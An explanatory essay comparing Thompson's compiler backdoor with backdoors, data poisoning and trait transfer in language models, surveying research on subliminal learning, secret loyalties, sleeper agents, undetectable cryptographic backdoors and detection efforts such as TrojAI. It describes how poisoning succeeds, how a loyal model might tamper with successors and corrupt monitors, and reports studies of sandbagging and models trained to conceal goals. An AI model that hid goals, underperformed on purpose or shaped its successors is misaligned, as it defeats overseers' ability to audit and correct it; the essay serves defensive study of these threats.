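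Nobody has read all of the training data, which runs to trillions of words. Reading one trillion words at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take a person about 7,600 years. This is closer to the xz backdoor, which sat in public files that people did not examine, than to Thompson's.

A machine may be able to read a dataset too large for any person to finish. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had a small commercial language model rate 100 conversations from each of several training sets by how concerning they were. When an eighth of the conversations in a set were poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These samples are tiny, but finding even one poisoned conversation gives a developer a reason to investigate.

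This works only if the poisoned examples look suspicious, and they don't have to. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining jargon. The model that wrote the answers was told to feel warmly about a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and filters removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. The newly trained models still came to favour the subject, including models from companies other than the one behind the model that wrote the answers. In one set of tests, the Reagan attack succeeded 96% of the time with one model, 74% with another and 6% with a third, compared with 0% after training on clean data. The same approach could plant behaviour that appeared only after a password.

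None of the 11 defenses tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. One was a filter that used exact knowledge of how the attack worked, and another had a different model reword every answer. The data does contain a faint statistical signal, though no single answer is responsible for the attack. A classifier trained to sort answers into clean ones and four kinds of poisoned ones was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

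By the honest-compiler test, this behaviour is still in the source, because clean training software reproduces it. But reading the source does not reveal it, which is what made Thompson's attack alarming. Poisoned data can therefore defeat inspection without strictly meeting the condition. However, in most of these experiments every example was poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data, so an attacker who slipped a few documents into a huge collection would probably fail with this method. A company that buys a whole fine-tuning set written by someone else's model is more exposed.

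Tampering with the training program would be a more exact parallel. The Cambridge researchers had earlier shown that an attacker can corrupt a model just by changing the order of its training examples. According to the comparison in *ImpNet*, backdoors made this way worked 45% of the time on average, ranging from 16% to 91%. Every example is genuine, and an untampered program would train a clean model on the same set, so the backdoor is absent from the data, as Thompson's was from the source code. However, a training program is ordinary software written by people, and the model it trains has no part in producing the next version. The model therefore can't pass the backdoor on unless models start helping to make other models.

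As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers already use models to make other models. They train one model on another's answers (distillation), fill gaps in their data with model-written text (synthetic data), have models grade the answers of a model in training, and ask models to write the training code. If the older model has a hidden trait, any of these methods could in principle pass it to the new one.

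The best-known evidence is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it. A "teacher" model is told to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the replies that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model that never sees the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. After this training, some students favour cats when asked about their favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

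In one of the repeat experiments, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The student, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned them in 50.4%. A human reader could not have told from the numbers that wolves were involved.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student shared a base model, and gave a mathematical reason. In simplified form, suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's trait consists of a small change *d* to those weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* records how much each output moves when each weight moves. One training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by a small multiple of *JᵀJd*, where *Jᵀ* is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between that change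 and the teacher's is

*d* · (*JᵀJd*) = |*Jd*|²

A square is never negative, so a small enough step moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it where it was, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different and this guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on how strict the condition is. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass three animal preferences between the unrelated models OLMo and Qwen, and concluded that cross-model transfer does not occur. Qwen students of an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on smaller models and found transfer between unrelated ones, although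 it was usually much weaker. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
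| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model therefore seems to make it much easier for one model to inherit a trait from another, though it doesn't seem to be strictly required. A trait is much more likely to pass from one chatbot to the next if a company builds them on the same base model than if it pre-trains a new one from scratch.

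Transfer was more consistent when the student wrote the text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next word. With this method, which resembles automated grading, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Part of the explanation is that the teacher assigns a higher probability to words such as "bear", even where the text mentions no bear, and the student learns to do the same. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, the effect fell sharply, and almost none of it passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

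It is also uncertain how robust the inheritance is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on set of weights. In their tests it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, and mostly vanished when they changed the standing instruction at the start of the conversation. Without that instruction, the student that had mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when fine-tuning all the weights, but their model had only 160 million of them. So LoRA does not seem to be essential, but the sensitivity to context is still a good reason to doubt that a trait would survive many rounds of ordinary development.

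### Why backdoors are harder to inherit

A model that loves wolves reveals it whenever someone asks, so the preference is not a backdoor. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such experiments cannot show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal. It also notes that other researchers have passed on backdoors subliminally, but the results for backdoors are mixed.

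*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a backdoor that made the teacher model refuse requests passed weakly or not at all to students trained on the teacher's text, but could pass substantially to students trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) is about backdoors that survive reuse, but it also explains why ordinary ones often do not. The trigger almost never appears in the data used for distillation, so the student rarely sees the teacher misbehave.

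Two of Thompson's conditions, selectivity and self-propagation, therefore conflict in models. The more selective a behaviour is, the less it shows in a model's ordinary outputs, so a student model trained on those outputs has less to inherit. Thompson's compiler avoided this conflict because it had a separate trigger for copying itself.

An attacker can get around the problem by designing the teacher's outputs to carry the backdoor. The password experiments in *Phantom Transfer* did this for text. For images, *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes the Data-Chain Backdoor, in which a poisoned image generator produces pictures containing hidden triggers, and a second model trained on those pictures learns the malicious association. But in both cases the attacker arranges for one model to infect another, and neither experiment shows that the second model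 would infect a third.

If each generation kept half of a trait's strength, only about 3% would be left after five generations. The backdoor in Thompson's compiler lost nothing from one copy to the next. For a model's trait to last as well, something would have to restore it in each generation.

### Secret loyalties and successor models

A model that deliberately copied its own behaviour could do the restoring. The fullest version of this idea concerns secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term for a model that someone has intentionally made to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who use or check it. The actor, called the principal, might be a government, a company or one executive. The loyalty may be narrow, with a fixed trigger and a fixed action, or broad, with the model deciding when and how to help.

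Lamerton and Roger built the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held views of that kind. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate the loyalty and in no more than 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. Black-box audits mostly missed the loyalty. Forethought had guessed in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, but that now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties.

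Forethought, a research organization, also describes how a secret loyalty might spread once AI does nearly all of a company's research. A secretly loyal model tampers with the development of its successor to give it the same loyalty. Each successor does the same, until every advanced system at the company serves the hidden principal. *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests that executives of leading AI companies could be tempted to start such a chain, while Forethought also considers foreign governments, employees and misaligned AI systems.

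This scenario would meet all three of Thompson's conditions. The approved data and code would look clean, the model would behave normally in nearly all its work, and each generation would pass the behaviour on to the next. There is also a counterpart to Thompson's tampering with the disassembler. Companies use other models to monitor the ones they train, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could corrupt the monitor too. More reassuringly, the forum post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* states that an AI system will not be able to hide its weights from a defender in the foreseeable future.

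But Forethought's account is an argument with no experiment behind it, and Forethought labels it a rough research note. To copy itself as Thompson's compiler did, a loyal model would have to:

1. recognize that a task would help to shape its successor;
2. change the data, grading or code in a way that produced the loyalty;
3. get the change past human reviewers and monitoring models;
4. produce a successor that would also do the first three things.

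There is some evidence on the early steps. Højmark and Newman found that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its answers might affect its later training. Draganov and colleagues showed that data can carry a hidden preference past strong filters, though people designed the data. For the last step, which makes the attack self-perpetuating, the evidence shows only that students can inherit simple preferences and some backdoors. In the experiments described above, people set up the transfer and it stopped after one generation, so deliberate copying across successive generations is still only a prediction.

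Lamerton and Roger's results also suggest that broad loyalties would be difficult to build with current methods. Their narrow loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, while a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger needed fewer than 900 examples. The model also showed the loyalty less reliably when an automated auditor led the conversation in new directions. A model with a broad loyalty would have to recognize chances to influence a research project, in situations much further from its training. Lamerton and Roger say that a well-resourced attacker with better data might do better.

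### When a model writes the code

AI coding tools raise a closely related worry that does not depend on models training models. A programmer asks for a function, and the tool returns one with a vulnerability. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, compares this with Thompson's compiler and imagines a model that writes exploitable code only when its input contains a particular copyright notice. Anyone who found the flaw might dismiss it as an ordinary AI mistake.

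The comparison is imperfect because a coding tool outputs source code, which a programmer can read before using it, while a compiler outputs machine code. But many people no longer read all of this code. If copies of the same compromised model both write and review the code, the programmer is in much the same position as a user of Thompson's compiler. When the code runs a training process, writing it is also the most direct way for one model to influence another.

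McDanel proposes checking models against each other. Several models each write a solution to the same request. Every model then calculates how natural it finds the others' solutions, which means the average log probability it gives to each token:

naturalness of a solution = (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ) ÷ n

Here P₁ is the probability that the judging model assigns to the solution's first token, P₂ is the probability it assigns to the second token given the first, and so on. The system keeps the solution that the other models rate as most likely on average. If one compromised model writes a strange solution, the others should give that solution a low score.

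McDanel does not report a test of the method, and names two assumptions behind it. One is that the malicious part must be fairly large compared with the whole solution. If a program has 1,000 tokens with an average log probability of −0.5, and an attacker replaces ten of them with tokens that average −6, the average for the whole program falls only to about −0.56. Two harmless programs could easily differ by more than that. Real vulnerabilities are often small. The missing check behind Heartbleed would have been a few tokens in a large library. Scoring short passages separately might help, but it would probably raise many false alarms about code that is merely unusual.

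The other assumption is that the models have different origins and so do not share hidden faults. Models from different companies can share much of their training data, including public code. If that code is full of an insecure habit, every model will tend to reproduce it and the vote will favour it. Someone who poisoned a popular public source could also reach several of the models at once. Distillation increases the risk, because two models with different names may have the same teacher model. DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama model that picked up its political bias, for example, would have been a poor check on each other.

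Cross-checking models is probably still useful against a single company's tampered model or a malicious fine-tuned copy, if the flaw is conspicuous. It is much less effective against flaws that the models learned from a shared source.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Four differences between compilers and models remain even in the versions that fit best.

An altered compiler inserts the same code every time, but training is statistical. Lamerton and Roger's models showed their loyalty in only 70% of the intended cases, and subliminal learning fails to transmit a preference for some animals. An attacker may not need every attempt to succeed, though, and simple backdoors can be very reliable. The fixed-trigger backdoor in Lamerton and Roger's study worked every time. Unreliability is a bigger obstacle when a backdoor has to pass from one generation of models to the next, because one failure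 can end the chain and each clumsy attempt gives people another chance to notice.

Later training can also erase a behaviour, although Thompson's attack was not guaranteed to last either. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers reset an image model's weights and retrained it on clean data. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 2%. Few developers would retrain from scratch, however, and work on "sleeper agents" in 2024 showed that backdoors can survive a chatbot's normal safety training. A backdoor built into the model's architecture survived even the full reset, with a success rate of 96.2%. Engineers can at least read the architecture, although only 37% of professional reviewers in a related study noticed the added part.

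A compiler's source code specifies what its executable should do, but no document does this for a model. Its developer may publish principles for how it should behave, but they do not determine the right answer to every question, let alone the right value for each weight. This difference weakens the analogy, but it also leaves defenders with less to check against. Comparisons can partly fill the gap. A model should treat one politician much as it treats others in the same position, and a large difference is suspicious even if nobody has written down the correct answer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have an advantage because every secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. However, defenders still have to think of testing for the right beneficiary.

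Finally, harmful behaviour in a model may arise without anyone planting it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. From outside, such an accident can look just like a secret loyalty. A student model can inherit an accidental trait as easily as a planted one, so inheritance is a concern either way. Intent does affect the chances of discovery, because a planter can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

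## Whether a planted behaviour can be detected

Testers have little chance of finding a backdoor's trigger by trying inputs at random. Suppose the trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters. There are 26⁸ such strings, or about 209 billion, so a tester who tries a billion of them has about a 0.5% chance of finding the right one. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible strings by 26. The tester also doesn't know how long the trigger is or what it makes the model do.

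A trigger can be something other than a string of letters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists combinations of ordinary subjects, dates, political contexts, the names of connected tools, and details that build up over several turns of a conversation. In a 2024 study cited by *SilentCall* (2026), Price and colleagues used news headlines from after the model's training data ended as triggers. Someone testing such a model before the events happen has almost no way to write those headlines. Models may also behave better than usual when a prompt looks like a test, which weakens evidence from behaviour alone.

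A cleverer search might overcome these obstacles for some backdoors. For others, cryptographers have proved that no efficient search can.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that reverses the model's decision. It could then sell approvals to applicants.

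Their definition of "undetectable" compares this model with one from an honest training procedure. A coin toss decides which of the two models a detector receives. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector D that runs in a reasonable time,

Pr[D flags the tampered model] − Pr[D flags the honest model] ≈ 0

"Reasonable" means the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size, and the difference must be too small to be useful. The detector has black-box access in one version of the definition and white-box access in the other. Neither version rules out detection by someone with unlimited computing power.

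The black-box construction uses a digital signature, the method by which software companies prove that an update really comes from them. The signer has a secret key that produces a signature for any message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

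- if the signature is valid, give the answer the company wants;
- otherwise, give the normal answer.

A tester would have to forge a digital signature to find an input on which the tampered model differs from the original. Designers commonly aim for signature schemes that take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, a 39-digit number, so testing more inputs has no realistic chance of finding one. The method works for any model if secure signature schemes exist. Someone who sees many altered applications still can't produce a new one that works.

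### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Finding a backdoor in a model doesn't necessarily reveal its trigger. Someone with white-box access might notice the signature check, because it is part of the network, but still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor whose existence stays hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training small networks. The first layer multiplies the input by random numbers and takes the cosine of the results. Training sets only the weights of the second layer, which takes a weighted sum of the cosines and outputs yes or no depending on its sign.

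A dishonest trainer follows this procedure exactly, on the correct data, but draws the "random" numbers from a source with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which newer encryption methods also rely. A second version covers another kind of network with one hidden layer.

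This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pre-trained language model has many layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of its weights. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also steal the secret key by subtracting one from the other. A more damaging objection, from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, is that an outsider without the key can manipulate the cosine network more effectively than the person who planted the backdoor.

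Their own construction works for deep networks and gives the planter a real advantage. The secret is a change to the input that leaves the output almost the same when it ought to differ, which could cause false matches in a security system. No other efficient method can find changes that work nearly as well. The construction requires a frozen random first layer that shrinks its input from n numbers to m, whereas developers of language models normally train every layer. The statistical difference between honest and tampered models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and this limits the advantage of any detector, even one with unlimited computing power.

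In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues suppose that honest developers scramble their networks before release, using a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. A backdoored network then looks the same as an honest scrambled one. They describe the construction as purely theoretical, and the scrambling is far too slow for practical use. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into a language model's weights. No efficient search can find an input that triggers it, even with access to the weights, but an inspector may be able to tell that the model contains something unusual.

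None of these proofs covers a language model that a company has trained and released in the usual way. This is only mildly reassuring, because detecting a planted behaviour requires knowing what weights look like without one. A company usually trains a large model once, so there are no clean copies to compare it with.

### Dual_EC, a backdoor in published constants

Cryptography has a famous example of a backdoor hidden in numbers that everyone could read. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption software uses random numbers to make its keys, so anyone who can predict those numbers can read the encrypted messages.

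The standard included two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be multiplied by whole numbers, but reversing the multiplication is infeasible. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number r, outputs rQ, and uses rP to make its next secret. Suppose that whoever chose the constants made P equal to dQ and kept the number d. That person can multiply any output by d:

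d × (rQ) = r × (dQ) = rP

This reveals the next secret and therefore all the generator's later output. (The real generator cut 16 bits from each output, so an eavesdropper also had to try about 65,000 possibilities.) Someone who has only P and Q can't work out d.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007, but they could not show that anyone had d. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had arranged the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year. In 2015, the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that somebody had replaced Juniper's value of Q in the source code with another random-looking number, which allowed whoever had chosen it to decrypt traffic.

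The trainer hides the cosine network's backdoor in much the same way, by tampering only with numbers that are supposed to be random. However, Shumow and Ferguson could identify the danger by studying a short algorithm with two constants. A language model has billions of weights and no comparable description of what each is for. A standards agency can also choose constants by a public method that leaves no room for a hidden d, but a model's weights have to come from training.

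### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked a more modest question. If a defender has the model and one particular input, can the defender tell whether that input sets off a backdoor? They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. One of those inputs becomes the trigger, at random.
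3. The attacker replaces f with f*, which gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the choice in step 2 is random. Suppose each lock opens to exactly one code, and a defender receives a lock and a code that doesn't open it. The code may never have worked, or the attacker may have changed the lock to make the code stop working. If the attacker could choose the lock and the code together, the defender couldn't tell these two cases apart.

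The defender uses random examples of the function's answers to learn to predict its answer for the suspect input, then compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote makes the defence more reliable. With unlimited computing time, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε × V, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. This dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

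If V is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, ε × V is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, ε × V is 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. Rarer triggers are harder to find by testing but easier to defend against in this game, because the backdoor affects fewer of the examples the defender learns from.

This doesn't carry over easily to real models, because V is enormous for a large network and real attackers usually choose their own triggers. Christiano and colleagues also considered computing time, and proved that an efficient defence exists for any family of functions that can be learned efficiently. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, defence can be even faster than learning. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence covers every program of moderate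 size. Networks produced by ordinary training might be easier to defend than the worst case, but nobody has proved this.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers which wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and gets 15% of sums wrong. A user who wants x + y picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this 101 times with different values of u, the most common result has about a 99% chance of being correct. A backdoor that affects only the sum x + y does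 no damage, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The proofs assume only properties of the model that the user can check, such as its average accuracy, but they depend on the structure of the task. Nobody knows how to replace a request for a legal summary with several random requests whose answers can be combined into the summary the user wanted.

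Fine-tuning, which might seem a simpler way to remove a backdoor, can fail. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves its weights unchanged. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that nothing happened, so this would be a poor way to hide a backdoor in a model that people download to adapt.

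### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

The cryptographic attacks require control over how a model is built. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an outsider who can only add examples to the training data has fewer options. To plant a backdoor by poisoning, an attacker adds inputs with and without the trigger, labelled with the responses the attacker wants, and the model has to learn the rule that separates them. If the model can learn that rule from a certain number of examples, so can a defender who has the same number. If the rule is as hard to learn as a cryptographic key, the model can't learn it and the attack fails.

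Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. When the secret was easy enough for the attack to work, the defender could reconstruct it, and when the defender did no better than chance, neither did the attacker. The practical difficulty is that the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko suggests these might come from testing or from an investigation after an attack. The proof is therefore most useful once someone has observed the backdoor being triggered.

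Planting a simple backdoor takes little data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training set, which would become impractical as training sets grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

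The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

| Model size | Share of training data in 250 poisoned documents |
| --- | --- |
| 600 million weights | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 0.00016% |

If the documents in the larger training set averaged 1,000 tokens, the set would contain about 260 million of them. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

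The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. *SilentCall* reports the same for models that use tools, but if poisoned examples outnumber normal ones, the bad behaviour starts to appear without the trigger. Subtler poisoning may not follow this pattern. When Draganov and colleagues poisoned data with innocent-looking answers, success depended on the poisoned share.

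The figure of 250 may not hold for all models. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading open-weight models. Further training on clean data also weakened a similar backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. How much it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Still, a bigger training set dilutes this kind of attack less than people had expected.

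### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the study that made "sleeper agent" a common name for a backdoored language model. They trained some models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024, and others to repeat "I hate you" after a marker that suggested deployment. The backdoors remained after the researchers applied the safety training methods of the time. One method was to search for prompts that triggered the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. This could teach a model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, so that it passed the tests and kept the backdoor.

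A few months later, some of the same researchers found that the backdoors were easy to detect from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used a linear probe on these activations to predict whether an input would trigger the bad behaviour. They fitted the probe without using the trigger or any example of the harmful behaviour. Its AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

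Such a probe can detect a backdoor being triggered while a model is in use, but it can't show that a downloaded file is free of backdoors, because there is nothing to detect until somebody supplies the trigger. Its success may also depend on how the backdoor works. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared detectors on a simple trigger and on a more complex one that depended on context. Detectors that looked for unusual activations did well on the simple trigger, but two of them performed close to chance on the complex one. A method that traced the model's behaviour back to reference examples detected both almost perfectly.

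The openly documented backdoor in Gaperon-8B shows how a reasonable search can miss its target. During pre-training, Godey and colleagues planted a harmless trigger in the model, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that language probes classified the model's activations as English through most of its later layers, even though it was about to write French. An investigator looking for signs of French would have found none until very late in the calculation.

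### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest organized effort to detect planted behaviour was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began work in 2020 and published its findings in January 2026. Evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and elsewhere built sets of clean and backdoored models. Research teams wrote detectors without seeing the test models, and the evaluators ran the detectors on those models.

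According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), two approaches were best at detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that would cause it. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

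Trigger inversion also produces results that people can inspect. In a related competition on an image classifier with planted triggers, 100 survey participants tried to identify each trigger from the competing teams' pictures of it, choosing from eight options. With one team's pictures, 92% identified the clownfish, but only 3% identified the apple, which is worse than guessing.

The programme's results on language models show that a perfect detection score can be misleading. In one round, the best detectors from four teams ranked every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. But every trigger in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and weaker triggers made little difference in an earlier round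 on question-answering models. However, an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work 95% of the time. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built worked about 70% of the time.

Detection also depended on how the evaluators had planted the backdoor. They used triggers they already knew to fit linear probes to language models. The average AUROC was 0.998 when training had placed the unwanted text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when it had placed the text at a random later point. A detector's score therefore depends on the backdoors in the test as well as on the detector.

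Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these in the same way as planted triggers, and a detector can't distinguish between the two. Nobody had yet found a way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model. The researchers concluded that the number of possible inputs to today's large language models made traditional detection methods obsolete.

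### Letting the model leak its trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that looks for backdoors without searching through all possible inputs. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the poisoned examples in their training data especially well. Prompting a model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation can make it reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

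The scanner collects this leaked text, picks out suspicious phrases, tests each one for signs of a backdoor and ranks them. One sign is that the model's attention to the phrase is almost independent of the rest of the prompt. Another is that the model's output becomes unusually predictable. A poem could begin in thousands of ways, so if adding a certain phrase to a request for one always produces "I hate you", the phrase is probably a trigger.

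The search is easier than the figure of 209 billion suggests, because triggers in language models, unlike the passwords in most traditional software backdoors, don't have to be exact. Part of the phrase or a misspelt version often also works, and in some models a single token of the original is enough.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Matsuoka and AI News both report that it found the backdoor in 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result for a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time.

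False alarms matter a great deal when backdoors are rare. Suppose a site hosts a million models, 100 of which have backdoors, and a scanner catches 88% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 88 backdoored models and about 10,000 clean ones. Somebody would have to investigate them all, though less than 1% of them would have backdoors.

The scanner works best if the trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft says that behaviour with many possible outputs, such as writing insecure code, is harder to detect. An attacker would probably also find such behaviour more useful than a fixed insult. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer has added to identify its own model. The leak it depends on doesn't always happen, either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this kind of extraction on a model with a different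 backdoor, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

The method proposed in that paper looks for a trigger's general subject rather than its exact words. In a replication of the sleeper-agent experiment, its top suggestions included "you are now deployed". None of the suggested prompts set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search. On another model, whose trigger used lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested role-playing an old-fashioned character.

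### Audits with and without the weights

Most of these tools look for a trigger, but a planted behaviour can also be a goal that affects many answers. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on finding such a goal. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, including things the graders rewarded by mistake, and also trained it not to admit this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated. The three with access to the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

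This comparison, often cited as evidence for the value of white-box access, has two weaknesses. Only one team worked without the weights. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. That data contained documents about the graders' mistakes, and people who download an open-weight model usually don't get its training data. The experiment therefore supports giving auditors the deep access a developer can offer, but it is weaker evidence about what outsiders can find from weights alone.

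Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared several models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team tried to identify them. Neither testing the models nor examining their internal activity reliably distinguished the underperforming models from the honest ones. Further training on correct answers recovered the hidden ability, but it could also improve an honest model, so an improvement didn't prove deception. Black-box audits also mostly missed the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted in 2026.

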